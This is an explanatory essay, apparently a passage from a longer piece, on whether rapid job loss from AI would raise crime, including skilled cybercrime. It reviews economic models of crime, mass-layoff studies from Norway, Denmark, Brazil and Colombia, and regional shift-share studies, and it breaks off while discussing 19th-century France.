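# Would rapid job loss caused by AI raise crime, including skilled cybercrime?

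## Why losing a job might lead to crime

Criminologists have long studied whether and how losing legal income or daily work makes people more likely to steal, defraud, fight or break other laws, and economists have studied it since the late 1960s. When the labour economist Richard Freeman reviewed the research in 1999, he found some relation between joblessness and crime, but not the overwhelming one many people expected. Hjalmarsson, Machin and Pinotti (2024) reviewed the question again 25 years later in *Crime and the Labor Market*. They had much better data, including a good deal on individuals after layoffs, and concluded that being out of work is an important cause of offending.

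AI systems might take over the work of many people within a few years. The Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on robots and drones on 8 December 2025, which eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* summarises. According to Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, the report includes a scenario in which people who have lost their jobs to automation turn to "cybercrime, vandalism, and organized theft". The scenario is not a forecast, and a Europol spokesperson said that the agency cannot predict the future.

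The scenario combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that rapid job loss would raise crime overall, mostly through more theft. The second is that displaced programmers, engineers and accountants would take up hacking or elaborate fraud. A wave of shoplifting by laid-off warehouse staff would support the first claim but be irrelevant to the second. A few hundred capable new hackers might do a lot of damage even though they would barely change national crime totals.

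### What the terms cover

Job displacement means losing a job because the employer closes or cuts the work, not because of the worker's conduct or choice. The official US definition is similar and covers people whose plant or company closed or moved, who had too little work to do, or whose employer abolished their position or shift. Using that definition, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who, between January 2023 and December 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years, about 746,000 more than in the previous survey period (*Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026). The definition depends on what happened to the job rather than why, so the total includes any jobs lost to AI without identifying them.

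In a mass layoff, a firm or plant sheds a large share of its staff, in many studies 30% or more within a year. Researchers study mass layoffs because a manager who dismisses only one person may well pick someone who drinks or steals, and that behavior would then explain both the dismissal and any later arrest. This explanation is much less likely when a plant lays off a third of its staff at once. *Job Displacement and Crime* (2019), a study of Norwegian men by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, counted a worker as displaced if he left a plant that had shrunk by more than 30% in the year he left, the year before or the year after.

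Property crime includes theft, burglary, vehicle theft and similar offences. White-collar crime, such as fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion, is non-violent crime committed for gain through deceit, concealment or breach of trust. Robbery has elements of both property crime and violent crime, because the robber takes property by force or threat.

There are two kinds of cybercrime. Cyber-dependent crime, such as breaking into a network or spreading malicious software, is only possible with computers. Cyber-enabled crime is an older kind of offence committed using computers, such as selling concert tickets that do not exist. Cyber-enabled crime often takes no technical skill, so a rise in online fraud would be weak evidence that programmers had turned to crime.

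### What crime records miss

Nobody observes crime directly. Researchers work from traces of it, and each trace loses something.

Counts of reported offences omit crimes that victims do not notice or report, which include most computer misuse. The Office for National Statistics, in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), estimated from household interviews that people experienced 817,000 incidents of computer misuse in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service recorded 62,241 such offences over the same period, about one for every thirteen estimated from the survey. The survey itself excludes crimes against businesses, which are the obvious target for a skilled intruder. In a separate government survey, 19% of British businesses said they had been victims of cybercrime within a year.

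Arrest figures depend on how the police behave as well as how offenders behave. Hjalmarsson and colleagues illustrate this problem by comparing countries. Richer countries have fewer homicides, which authorities everywhere record fairly well, but they appear to have more burglaries, probably at least partly because victims report more and police record more. Charges include some people whom a court will acquit. Convictions are stronger evidence of guilt, but they leave out every case in which investigators never found a suspect or prosecutors dropped the matter. Official statistics on case outcomes do not fill the gap, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* covers only offences that the police have already recorded.

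Victim surveys avoid most of these problems, but victims seldom know whether the thief had recently lost a job. To connect layoffs with crime, researchers must match employment records to named people, so they have to rely on charges or convictions despite the gaps in those records. The gaps are probably widest for the skilled workers in the second claim. Isaac Ehrlich, one of the founders of the economics of crime, argued in *On the Relation between Education and Crime* (1975) that educated offenders are likely to be better at escaping arrest, so police and prison data understate how educated offenders are. An absence of software engineers from court records is therefore weaker evidence that they rarely commit crimes than it may seem.

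### Crime as a choice under risk

The standard economic account comes from Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, dropped the idea that criminals have a special psychology. People commit an offence, he proposed, when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. "Utility" is the economists' word for how much an outcome is worth to the person. If Y is the offender's position after a successful crime, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and L the position of someone who stays honest, the person offends when

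(1 − p) × U(Y) + p × U(Y − f) > U(L)

The left side averages the utility of getting away with the crime and the utility of being convicted, weighted by how likely each is. Legal income appears on both sides, and an invented example shows the effect of losing it. Suppose a crime yields 1,000 and the police have a 10% chance of catching the offender, who then ends up with only 500 in all. Suppose also that utility is the natural logarithm of money, so each doubling of income adds the same utility and an extra 1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

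| Legal income | Utility of staying honest | Expected utility of the crime | Advantage of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (in work) | 8.294 | 8.287 | −0.007 |
| 1,000 (job lost, no benefit) | 6.908 | 7.462 | +0.55 |
| 3,200 (job lost, with benefit) | 8.071 | 8.130 | +0.06 |

A worker with an income of 4,000 narrowly decides against the crime, but the same person with an income of 1,000 commits it. At the lower income, gaining another 1,000 is worth about three times as much, and the expected pain of ending up with 500 if caught is only a third as great because there is less to lose. An unemployment benefit that brings income back to 3,200 removes nearly all of the advantage of offending, which is why, in theory, benefits should offset the effect of a layoff.

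The example also shows that the effect of losing income depends heavily on how much a person had to begin with. The switch from honesty to crime comes at an income of about 3,900. Someone whose income falls from 20,000 to 10,000 loses far more money than someone who starts just above that threshold, but remains well above it and does not turn to crime. On this reasoning, job loss pushes people into crime if they were already close to the threshold, and a professional with savings or a working spouse may stay far above it.

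This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the person dislikes risk, which logarithmic utility implies. Becker took the evidence of his day to suggest that offenders on balance like risk, because they seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. A person indifferent to risk would commit this crime even while earning 4,000, since its average result is 4,550, so the layoff would change nothing. The second assumption is that conscience plays no part. Becker allowed for conscience through a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to break the law, and its effect must be powerful, because most people who lose their jobs do not become criminals. A distaste for crime worth 0.6 on the table's scale would be enough to deter even the person on 1,000.

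### Dividing time between legal and illegal work

Many offenders have jobs. Freeman described a typical young man who works, robs a stranger in an empty street and sells drugs at the weekend. Ehrlich's 1973 model fits such people better than Becker's because it lets a person divide their time between legal and illegal activity instead of making a single choice between crime and something else.

Yaniv (2009), in *The allocation of time to crime*, gives a compact version. A person has T hours and spends S of them on crime. Crime brings in m(S), legal work brings in w(T − S), and with probability p the offender pays a penalty F(S) that grows with the time spent on crime. In both occupations each further hour pays less than the one before. Someone who has so far spent no time on crime will start if

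m′(0) − w′(T) > p × F′(0)

In other words, the first hour of crime must pay more than the hour of legal work it replaces, by more than the expected penalty for that hour. A layoff widens the gap in pay by pushing w′ towards zero. A pay cut also widens it, which matters because AI could lower the pay for a skill without putting the person who has it out of work.

Ehrlich also argued that legal work carries a risk of unemployment, and that a rise in this risk makes it less attractive even before anyone loses a job. In his model, cautious people have a reason to combine legal and illegal work, because the legal wage insures them against a bad period in crime. The model therefore suggests a good deal of part-time crime by people who still have some legal income, and fewer complete switches from legal work to crime.

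The theory makes no firm prediction for educated workers. Ehrlich reasoned that schooling does little for a burglar but may raise the takings from fraud, forgery or embezzlement about as much as it raises a salary. Training need not deter crime if it raises legal earnings, illegal earnings and the losses from punishment in the same proportion, but it deters strongly if it is useful only in lawful work. A criminal record is also especially damaging to someone whose high pay depends on one profession. If AI caused a security engineer's profession to collapse, the engineer would therefore have less to lose from a conviction. But crime would become more tempting only if criminals still paid well for the skills that employers no longer wanted.

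### Four channels from a layoff to an offence

The models are mostly about money. Later researchers have tried to separate four ways job loss might lead to crime. These can operate together, but they produce different patterns in the data.

The need to replace lost income is the explanation closest to Becker's economic model of crime. It should lead to more theft, fraud and drug dealing, especially among people with too little savings or credit to keep up their spending once their pay stops.

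Losing a job may also lead to crime by giving people more free time. Rege and colleagues connect this idea to Ehrlich, who argues that a person gives up nothing by spending an idle hour on crime, and to criminologists who emphasise routine. In the criminologists' view, people with unstructured days have more opportunities for crime and spend more time in places where others are drinking or taking drugs. If free time matters, offences of every kind should rise more on working days than at weekends. Ludwig and Schnepel (2024) point out in *Does Nothing Stop a Bullet Like a Job?* that this effect is limited because violence in the United States is concentrated in the evenings and at weekends, when people with ordinary jobs would be free anyway. The same limit applies to hacking, which an employed programmer can do at night.

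The third way job loss might lead to crime is through distress and weakened self-control, which may not depend on lost income. Job loss causes strain, and some psychologists hold that strain uses up a limited capacity for restraint. If so, job loss should lead to more fights, drunkenness and drug use, offences that bring in no money. The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi, however, treated self-control as a trait that varies between people and affects how they fare at school and at work. On their view, impulsive people both lose jobs and commit crimes, and the job loss itself may not cause the crime. To distinguish these explanations, a study must account for such differences between people, as studies of mass layoffs try to do.

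Finally, job loss can reduce some crimes by taking away the access they require. Ehrlich noted that a person must hold a particular job to embezzle from it. Ludwig and Schnepel make a similar point about shops and warehouses, where employees are among the main sources of missing stock. A job provides account numbers, passwords, knowledge of who checks what, and the trust of colleagues. A layoff takes most of these away, at least once the employer has closed the accounts. A bookkeeper who is laid off therefore has more motive to steal but much less opportunity. Burglars and outside hackers do not need this access, so the same wave of layoffs could increase their crimes while reducing theft by employees.

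### Percentages, counts and harm

Studies in this field usually report percentage increases, which are easy to misread. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 workers offend in an ordinary year, which is the baseline rate. A 20% rise would bring the rate to 12 in 1,000, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, while a rise of 20 percentage points would bring it to 210 in 1,000. Rege and colleagues found a rise of about 60% in property crime among displaced men, but they caution that this applies to a much lower baseline than their figure for crime as a whole.

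The same percentage rise adds fewer offenders when a crime is rarer. If the invented 20% rise held for all 3.3 million displaced Americans in the official count, it would add 6,600 offenders. If one in 100,000 of them would ordinarily have hacked for money, also an invented figure, doubling that rate would add 33.

The harm done by extra crime depends on the type of crime, so Ludwig and Schnepel distinguish "crime", the number of offences, from "the crime problem", the harm they do. More than 80% of crimes in the United States are property offences, so any explanation of the overall crime rate is largely an explanation of theft. Murders are only 0.2% of crimes in American cities, but they seem to account for nearly 70% of the social harm. These harm estimates are based on what people would pay to prevent each offence: $44,500 for a burglary, $413,000 for an armed robbery and $17.3 million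 for a murder. By this measure, one murder does as much harm as almost 400 burglaries. Ludwig and Schnepel read the American evidence as showing that economic hardship drives property crime and has little systematic effect on violence. If so, a jump in unemployment could raise the number of crimes noticeably but the total harm by much less.

Skilled cybercrime could depart from that pattern in the other direction, because a few capable offenders committing the largest frauds could add a great deal to total losses without much changing the number of frauds. Fraud losses are already very uneven. The Office for National Statistics found that, of the frauds that cost victims in England and Wales money in the year to March 2025, 70% cost them less than £250 and 1% cost £10,000 or more.

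## What happened to individual workers after mass layoffs

Economists studying Norway, Denmark, Brazil and Colombia have linked individual workers' employment records to police or court records and followed those workers through mass layoffs. In all four countries, workers who lost their jobs went on to offend more than similar workers who kept theirs. These studies are the closest we have to a direct test of whether job loss raises crime, but they provide much less evidence on whether educated workers, such as programmers and accountants, respond in the same way.

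### Comparing men who lost their jobs with men who kept them

Studying mass layoffs removes the most likely source of error in comparing workers who lose their jobs with those who keep them, which is that managers may single out workers who drink or steal. But the two groups can still differ. Among the Norwegian men whom Rege and colleagues studied, those who would later lose their jobs were in more trouble with the police years before the layoffs, perhaps because unstable plants attract less settled workers. Simply comparing the two groups after the layoffs would have made this existing difference look like an effect of job loss.

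The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the old gap from the new one:

effect of the layoff = gap between the groups after it − gap between the groups before it

In the Norwegian data, for example, the displaced men were already more likely than the comparison group to face a criminal charge before the layoff. After adjusting for age and calendar year, the gap averaged 0.44 percentage points from five to two years before the layoff (0.38, 0.41, 0.54 and 0.43 in successive years). It was 0.82 points in the year of the layoff, so the estimated effect is 0.82 minus 0.44, or 0.38 points.

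Researchers fit one equation to all the years together. They treat a man's chance of offending in a given year as the sum of a fixed amount for belonging to the displaced group, an amount for that year that both groups share, amounts for characteristics such as his age and schooling, and an extra amount that applies only to displaced men from around the time of the layoff. The extra amount is the estimated effect of the layoff. The shared yearly amount accounts for anything that changes crime for everybody, such as a police crackdown.

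These findings assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the layoff. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the gap was already widening. The Norwegian gap fluctuated slightly with no clear trend. *Job Displacement and Crime: Evidence from Danish Microdata* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2016) found no significant change in Danish men's offending in the years before they lost their jobs. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) found no drift before the layoff, even in monthly data. This check cannot detect a separate shock that hit the displaced men at the same moment as the layoff, but it is hard to think of one that would coincide with layoffs spread over many firms and several years.

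Even in a mass layoff, employers can choose some of the workers they dismiss, and they may choose those who were about to get into trouble. To test for this, Rege and colleagues looked separately at plants that shrank by more than 90%, where managers had almost no choice. Workers' odds of being charged with a crime in the year of displacement rose by 18% at those plants, compared with 20% across all mass layoffs. The result also held for complete plant closures in Brazil.

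A harder problem is that crime may cause the job loss. In Norway, charges had already risen by about 0.2 points in the year before the recorded layoff. Some of that rise could be a response to the coming layoff, because Norwegian workers usually get at least three months' notice and many can see a plant failing well before then. Some could be clerical, because registers sometimes record a departure late. But some employers may have dismissed men because the police had charged them, and Rege and colleagues could not rule this out. When they dropped every man with a charge in the year before the layoff, the rise in the odds shrank from 20% to 16%. That test is too severe, since it also excludes men who offended because they knew they would lose their jobs. The more precise Danish records give the day of the offence and the week in which unemployment began, so Bennett and Ouazad could count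 only offences that came after the job loss.

### How much offending rose

The Norwegian study covers 361,385 men aged 18 to 40 who worked full-time and had been at their plant for at least two years. About 84,000 of them lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1997 and 2006. In an ordinary year, police charged 1.96% of the comparison group with a crime, so the extra 0.38 percentage points among men who lost their jobs is an increase of about 20%.

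Bennett and Ouazad followed 102,376 Danish men born between 1945 and 1960 who had been with the same firm for at least three years by 1989. They counted an offence only if a court later convicted the man. Among those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 1994, the chance of committing an offence rose by 0.52 percentage points in the year of the layoff, and the chance of committing a property crime rose by 0.38 points.

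The percentage increase in these Danish figures depends on the baseline. Bennett and Ouazad report a 26% rise in all crime, measured against the 1.91% conviction rate of all Danish men born in those years. (Their abstract applies the 26% to property crime, apparently by mistake.) The increase is nearly 40% when measured against the displaced men's own earlier rate of 1.33%, which was lower because men with steady jobs offend less than average. The displaced men's earlier rate for property crime was only 0.13%, so their property offending roughly quadrupled.

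The whole rise in property crime in the year of displacement comes to about eleven offenders, if the sample included roughly 3,000 displaced men. That sample size is inferred from the published results, in which each additional offender raises the estimate by a visible step. Given the margin of error, the 0.52-point estimate for all crime could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point.

Two later versions of the Danish study, both titled *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, support its design. Bennett and Ouazad (2018) traced a significant share of the layoffs to growing manufacturing imports and the Nordic financial crisis, which were unrelated to individual workers' conduct. The journal article, Bennett and Ouazad (2020), covered the same kind of worker and the same layoff years and again found no trend in crime before the layoffs, though much of it concerned reforms of unemployment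 benefit. The effect sizes quoted here come from the 2016 working paper and may have changed in revision.

Britto and colleagues had a large enough sample in Brazil to estimate the effect of job loss on prosecution very precisely. They linked employment records for all men in formal jobs to criminal court cases by full name, keeping only men whose names were unique in the country. About half of Brazilian adults have a unique name, because most people carry surnames from both parents. The researchers defined a mass layoff as a firm with at least 15 workers dismissing at least a third of them within a year. They matched each man who lost his job in a mass layoff to one who kept his job that year and had the same birth year, length of service, pay band, industry, state and firm size. Over the following four years, the laid-off men's yearly chance of prosecution rose by an average of 0.12 percentage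 points from a base of 0.52%, an increase of 23%.

The Brazilian base rate is too low because over 6 million of the 14.5 million criminal cases are missing the defendant's name. Correcting for this would roughly double both the base rate and the percentage-point increase, so the percentage increase would stay the same.

*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia*, by Khanna, Medina and colleagues, matched workers to arrests in Medellín using data from 2006 to 2015. Mass layoffs immediately reduced displaced workers' earnings and made arrest more likely, both for them and for other young people in their families. The increase in arrests was smaller for workers in booming sectors, who had better chances of finding another legal job.

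| Country | Who lost the job | What counts as a crime | Yearly rate without the layoff | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Men aged 18–40 with at least 2 years at the plant | Police charge | 1.96% | 0.38 points (about 20%) in the first year |
| Denmark | Men aged about 30–49 with at least 3 years at the firm | Offence that led to a conviction | 1.33% | 0.52 points (about 39%) in the first year |
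| Brazil | Men aged 20–50 with any length of service | Criminal court case | 0.52% | 0.12 points (23%), averaged over four years |

The rates in the table are a poor guide to which country has more crime. Nearly half of the Norwegian charges are for serious traffic offences, for example, and the Brazilian figures leave out domestic violence and sexual offences because courts often keep those cases secret. The percentages are easier to compare, and they are fairly similar for such different countries.

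The increases are small in absolute terms. For every 1,000 men who lost their jobs, about four more in Norway, five more in Denmark and one more in Brazil became recorded offenders in a year because of the layoff. Rege and colleagues estimated the total for Norway by assuming that 50,000 men under 40 lose their jobs each year and adding up the effects over the year of job loss and the five years after it. They found that about 800 more people would be charged per year, roughly 1% of the 84,000 people Norwegian police charged in 2010.

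These figures are averages over everyone who left in a mass layoff, including men who found another job immediately. The effect on those who stayed out of work was presumably larger. Rege and colleagues advise against calculating it by dividing the rise in crime by the fall in employment. That would be valid only if layoffs affected crime only through unemployment, and their results suggest that they also affect it in other ways.

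### Which crimes rose, and on which days

Crimes that bring in money rose most. In Norway, the 60% rise in property crime added only 0.05 percentage points to the share of men charged with such an offence in a year, because that share was normally about one in 1,000. In Brazil, prosecutions for economically motivated crime rose by 43%. Robbery rose by 91% and drug offences by more than half.

Whether these results apply to skilled crime depends on what each crime category includes. The Norwegian category of property crime covers burglary, theft, vehicle theft and handling stolen goods, but not fraud, forgery or embezzlement. The Brazilian category combines fraud, corruption and tax evasion with robbery and drug trafficking, so the 43% figure doesn't show whether fraud rose. Only the Danish study gives a useful breakdown. Of the property crimes that displaced men committed, 62% were theft,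 10% fraud and 5.5% forgery. The mix was much the same among Danish men in general, so there is no sign that job loss pushed these men towards deception in particular.

Other crimes rose too, at least in the larger samples. Brazilian prosecutions rose by 17% for violent crime and 32% for homicide. Norwegian charges rose by about 20% for violence and about a third for offenses involving alcohol or drugs. Bennett and Ouazad found no increase in violence in Denmark, but they were very unlikely to detect one, because only about 0.13% of Danish men in these age groups were convicted of violence in a given year. A 17% rise like Brazil's would have added less than one offender per 3,000 men.

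Having more free time might explain a rise in assaults and drunkenness, since lost income alone does not. The Norwegian records give the date of each offence, so Rege and colleagues could test this by checking whether crime rose mainly on working days.

Alcohol and drug offences and serious traffic offences rose more on working days than at weekends. Property crime rose about as much at weekends as during the week, which suggests that the men stole because they had lost income rather than because they had more free time. Violent crime rose only slightly more on working days, and the estimates were too imprecise to settle much. The comparison is also less suited to violence, because potential victims are easier to come across at weekends.

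The Brazilian evidence also counts against the idea that free time is the main cause of crime for money. Men who qualified for unemployment benefit stayed out of work longer than men who just missed qualifying, yet fewer of them faced prosecution while the payments lasted.

Distress probably also plays a part. In Norway, charges for violence and for alcohol and drugs were already higher in the year before the layoff, when the men were still working and earning but may have known they would lose their jobs. In Brazil, prosecutions for disobeying the authorities rose by 44% and those for traffic offences by 12%, although neither offence brings in money. But none of the researchers measured distress directly, and the early rise in Norway could partly reflect employers dismissing men who were already in trouble.

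Lost income is the best-supported explanation for theft after layoffs, while idleness and distress seem to matter more for offences involving alcohol, driving or fighting. Fraud and hacking for profit are closer to theft, so if job loss increases them at all, it should do so mainly by leaving people short of money. It is therefore important to know which workers run short.

### Who responded most

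Britto and colleagues had enough data to identify which workers were most affected by a layoff. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups that respond differently to a layoff, then estimates the effects on workers whose data weren't used to choose the splits. The predicted rise in the chance of prosecution ranged from 7% in the least affected tenth to 68% in the most affected tenth.

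Age and length of service accounted for about two-thirds of the splits. Workers with above-median effects were 29 years old on average and had been in the job for 13 months, compared with 33 years and 24 months for the rest. Both halves averaged 10.1 years of schooling, and their earnings were similar, at 2.0 and 2.2 times the minimum wage. Local conditions, such as the homicide rate or inequality, hardly mattered, which is surprising in a country as varied as Brazil.

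Britto and colleagues think that the young and the recently hired respond more to losing a job because they have less money to fall back on. Brazil's severance system supports this. A dismissed worker gets compulsory savings and severance pay worth about 1.36 months' wages for each year of service, so someone with 13 months in the job leaves with about six weeks' pay, while someone with ten years leaves with more than a year's. But young men and new recruits differ from other workers in many ways, including how often they offend to begin with, so the pattern does not prove that having less money is the reason.

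In Denmark, Bennett and Ouazad found that property crime rose by 0.97 percentage points in the year of displacement among men who had at most finished high school. They found no significant increase among men with vocational training or university degrees. These results seem to suggest that job loss does not raise crime among professionals, whereas in Brazil education offered no protection. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, for several reasons.

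One possible explanation is that the two studies looked at different men. Bennett and Ouazad's Danish sample included only men who were at least 30 by the time of the layoffs and had spent at least three years with the firm, which excluded most of the kinds of workers who responded strongly in Brazil. Among the settled men who remained, level of schooling may have indicated who was short of money or had poor prospects. Other Danish results are consistent with this. The effect was large, about 0.9 points, only for men whose family income was far below average. Property crime rose by 0.97 points among men who were the only adult in the household and by a statistically insignificant 0.19 points where there were at least two adults, although in Brazil having a stable partner made no difference. Men with vocational training lost their jobs at more than twice the rate of the least educated, but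 workers with that training had the lowest unemployment of the three education groups in later years, so many of the men probably found new work fairly soon.

The Brazilian sample contained few professionals. Its workers averaged ten years of schooling and earned about two minimum wages, so the finding that education does not matter mostly compares people who left school at different ages and provides little evidence about engineers. Brazilian unemployment benefit also replaces the whole wage of someone on the minimum but only about two-thirds for someone at the benefit ceiling. The lowest-paid therefore did not lose the largest share of their income at first, which may be why earnings predicted so little.

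The studies also measure effects in different units. Britto and colleagues compared percentage increases in Brazil, while Bennett and Ouazad compared percentage-point increases in Denmark. Suppose that job loss raises offending by 25% in every group. If 2% of unskilled workers and 0.2% of graduates offend in a normal year, the increase is 0.5 percentage points for unskilled workers and 0.05 for graduates. The first method would correctly show no difference by education, and the second would correctly show a large one.

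Finally, the Danish finding on graduates is based on very few cases. The estimates for graduates change from year to year in steps of about 0.28 percentage points, the change one offender would make in a group of about 350 men. None of them seems to have been convicted of a property crime committed in the year they lost their jobs. Even with no offenders among 350 men, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, close to the increase that Bennett and Ouazad found among the least educated. Four years after the layoffs, the estimate for graduates was 0.75 points above the reference level, which was also statistically insignificant and probably reflected two or three offenders. By the same reasoning, the 0.97-point rise among the least educated represents only seven or eight extra offenders.

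These studies cannot show whether professionals commit more crime after being laid off. If the Brazilian pattern carries over, the percentage increase among professionals could be similar to that among other workers, but it would add few offenders because professionals' initial crime rate is much lower. Under the same pattern, someone a year into a first job, with debts and no savings, would be more likely to offend than a senior engineer with long service and a large severance payment.

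### How long the effect lasted, and who else it reached

In Norway the effect faded. When Rege and colleagues compared each man with his own earlier record, the increase in charges fell from 0.35 points in the year of the layoff to 0.22 points two years later, and by the fourth year they could no longer distinguish it from zero. In other versions of their model, the increase declined more slowly, and some of it remained after five years.

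In Brazil, prosecutions rose in the first year after the layoffs and stayed at the higher level for all four years that the data cover. The Danish estimates vary a lot from year to year, as expected with so few offenders, but property crime was still 0.42 points above its earlier level in the seventh year.

How quickly people returned to work may explain some of the difference. At the end of the year in which they lost their jobs, displaced Norwegians were 33 percentage points less likely to be in full-time work than they would otherwise have been. Two years later the gap was 6 points. Displaced Brazilians recovered much more slowly, and four years after the layoff their formal earnings were still 26% lower, although some had found informal work that does not appear in the registers.

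One crime can also lead to more. Britto and colleagues looked separately at men with and without an earlier prosecution. The increase in first prosecutions peaked in the year after the layoff and then slowly declined, while the increase in repeat prosecutions grew. Job loss seems to have led some men to commit crimes for the first time, and some of them seem to have kept offending. A conviction makes legal work harder to get. In Denmark, displaced men who went to prison later lost at least 14,000 kroner a year in earnings beyond what their time in prison could explain, although these men may have had other problems that held down their pay.

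Layoff studies do not include people who never get a first job. Rege and colleagues cite Bell, Bindler and Machin, who found that people who leave school during a recession are significantly more likely to go on to a life of crime than those who enter a healthy labour market. If employers respond to new technology by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff, that finding may be more relevant than any estimate for displaced workers.

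The effect also spread within families. In Brazil, sons who lived with a displaced parent became 18% more likely to face prosecution, an increase of 0.19 percentage points from a base of 1.06%. The sons were 22 on average, and their own employment did not change, so they had not lost wages or gained free time. Britto and colleagues infer that the whole household was short of money, though parental stress or weaker supervision might also explain the increase. Britto and colleagues found no significant effect on brothers or on the male partners of displaced women. The family data come from a register for social programmes, which covers poorer households, so the results may not apply to the children of professionals.

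The Danish evidence on sons is weaker. Bennett and Ouazad found that offending by younger men in the family rose by 0.46 points one year after the layoff when they included sons who had since left home. They found no significant rise in the other years, or when they counted only sons still in the household. One significant result among several years of estimates could easily be chance. Still, the Colombian study also found more arrests among young relatives, so counting only displaced workers probably understates the crime that follows a layoff.

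### What the layoff studies leave out

The Norwegian, Danish and Brazilian estimates for displaced workers cover only men. Men account for 81% of prosecutions in the Brazilian data and 86% of Danish convictions, and the researchers doubted that they could measure effects precisely for women. Excluding women is reasonable in a study of burglary, but it is a more serious gap for office work, where many of the people at risk of losing their jobs are women.

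The studies also count only crimes that the authorities traced to a named person. Police might watch unemployed men more closely, which would make it look as though they offended more. Britto and colleagues tested this by looking at people caught in the act, since officers have less discretion in those cases. The increase was even larger among them, at 134%, partly because such arrests often involve robbery and drug dealing. Closer policing is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the test works only for crimes that a police officer can interrupt, so it doesn't cover offences committed from home against a victim abroad, and none of the studies reports hacking separately.

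The data are also old. The Danish layoffs took place in the early 1990s, the Norwegian ones between 1997 and 2006, and the Brazilian ones between 2012 and 2014, with court cases up to 2017. Workers who wanted to commit fraud online in those years had fewer tools and ready-made services to help them than they would have now.

Perhaps the most important limit is that most of these workers had other jobs to go to. Norwegian unemployment was 2.5% in 2007, and a man who lost his job at one plant could often do similar work at another. If a new technology made the same occupation redundant everywhere at once, displaced workers would take longer to find a job and use up more of their savings. Rege and colleagues expect a larger effect on crime in such conditions, and the Colombian result for booming sectors fits that expectation. In Brazil, Britto and colleagues found only weak signs that the largest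 layoffs had bigger effects per worker, but even those layoffs were at single firms and did not eliminate an occupation.

Difference-in-differences measures how much more the displaced men offended than men who kept their jobs, so it also misses any increase in crime common to both groups. Such an increase could occur if a wave of layoffs also cut the pay of the remaining workers, closed local shops and strained the police budget. Researchers can detect it only by comparing whole towns or regions.

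## What happened to crime in places hit by unemployment, imports and robots

Studies that compare counties, states or regions that lost many jobs with others that lost few measure crime by everyone affected by a local slump, not only laid-off workers. Most of these studies use police counts of offences, which include crimes by women, teenagers and people the police never caught.

Area studies can't show who committed the extra crimes. If burglary rises after a factory closes, the burglar could be a former machinist, his son or someone who never worked there. These studies also combine the effects of everything that changes in a local slump. Hjalmarsson and colleagues point out that if a town responds to a slump by cutting its police, researchers will attribute crime caused by the cuts to unemployment. If the town expects trouble and spends more on police or on poor families, unemployment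 will look less harmful than it is. And because a small number of repeat offenders commit most crime, even a large effect on people who lose their jobs can be too small to detect in a county-wide average, especially for murder and other rare crimes.

### How a shift-share instrument works

Unemployment and crime can rise together even if job loss doesn't cause crime. Employers may leave a city because of its crime, and people with criminal records struggle to find work. To isolate the effect of job loss, researchers look for what economists call an instrument, something that reduces the number of jobs in a place but has no other connection with its crime rate.

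Many of the studies below use a shift-share instrument, which predicts a place's job losses from two facts: which industries it depended on years earlier (the share), and what later happened to those industries across the country or abroad (the shift). The version in a study of crime and local economies by de Blasio et al. (2016) amounts to

predicted change in local jobs = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 2001 × national percentage change in that industry's jobs)

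Suppose employment in car-making falls by 10% nationally while hospital employment grows by 2%. A town with 40% of its jobs in car plants and 60% in hospitals has a predicted employment change of 0.4 × (−10%) + 0.6 × 2%, or −2.8%. A town with 5% in car plants and 95% in hospitals has a predicted change of +1.4%. The only local information in the calculation is each town's old mix of industries, so a local crime wave cannot have produced the difference. The researcher then tests whether crime moved with the part of local unemployment that the prediction accounts for.

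The method gives misleading results if crime in car towns would have risen anyway, or if the slump in car-making affected crime there through something other than jobs, such as the police budget. Researchers can check for the first problem by comparing earlier crime trends, as in the layoff studies, but the second is harder to rule out.

A shift-share estimate also applies only to people who lose work when the chosen industries shrink, and in nearly all of this research they are factory workers. The results are therefore direct evidence on whether job loss raises theft, but only weak evidence on what programmers or accountants would do if they lost their jobs.

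### Unemployment rates and property crime

In *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime*, Raphael and Winter-Ebmer (2001) used changes in state unemployment caused by military contracts and by oil shocks, which hurt some American states more than others. The federal government sets military spending mainly in response to events abroad, so a state that loses contracts probably didn't lose them because of local crime. Unemployment raised property crime in every version of their model, but the evidence that it raised violent crime was much weaker.

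In a working version with the same title, Raphael and Winter-Ebmer (1998) explained why earlier researchers might have found so little effect. In a recession people drink less alcohol, and they may also buy fewer things worth stealing and guard what they have more carefully. These changes reduce crime while unemployment increases it, so a simple comparison shows only the net result. When Raphael and Winter-Ebmer added alcohol consumption to their model, the estimated effect of unemployment rose in 17 of 18 comparisons. Such estimates can also depend heavily on the model. The instrumented effect on ordinary theft was about 11% per percentage point of unemployment, but it dropped to nearly zero once they allowed each state its own long-run trend.

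The effect of drink is clearer in nineteenth-century France, where the phylloxera blight spread from one wine region to the next and ruined the growers. Hjalmarsson and colleagues describe a study by Bignon and co-authors, which found that property crime rose as incomes collapsed but violent crime fell, apparently because wine had become scarce and expensive.

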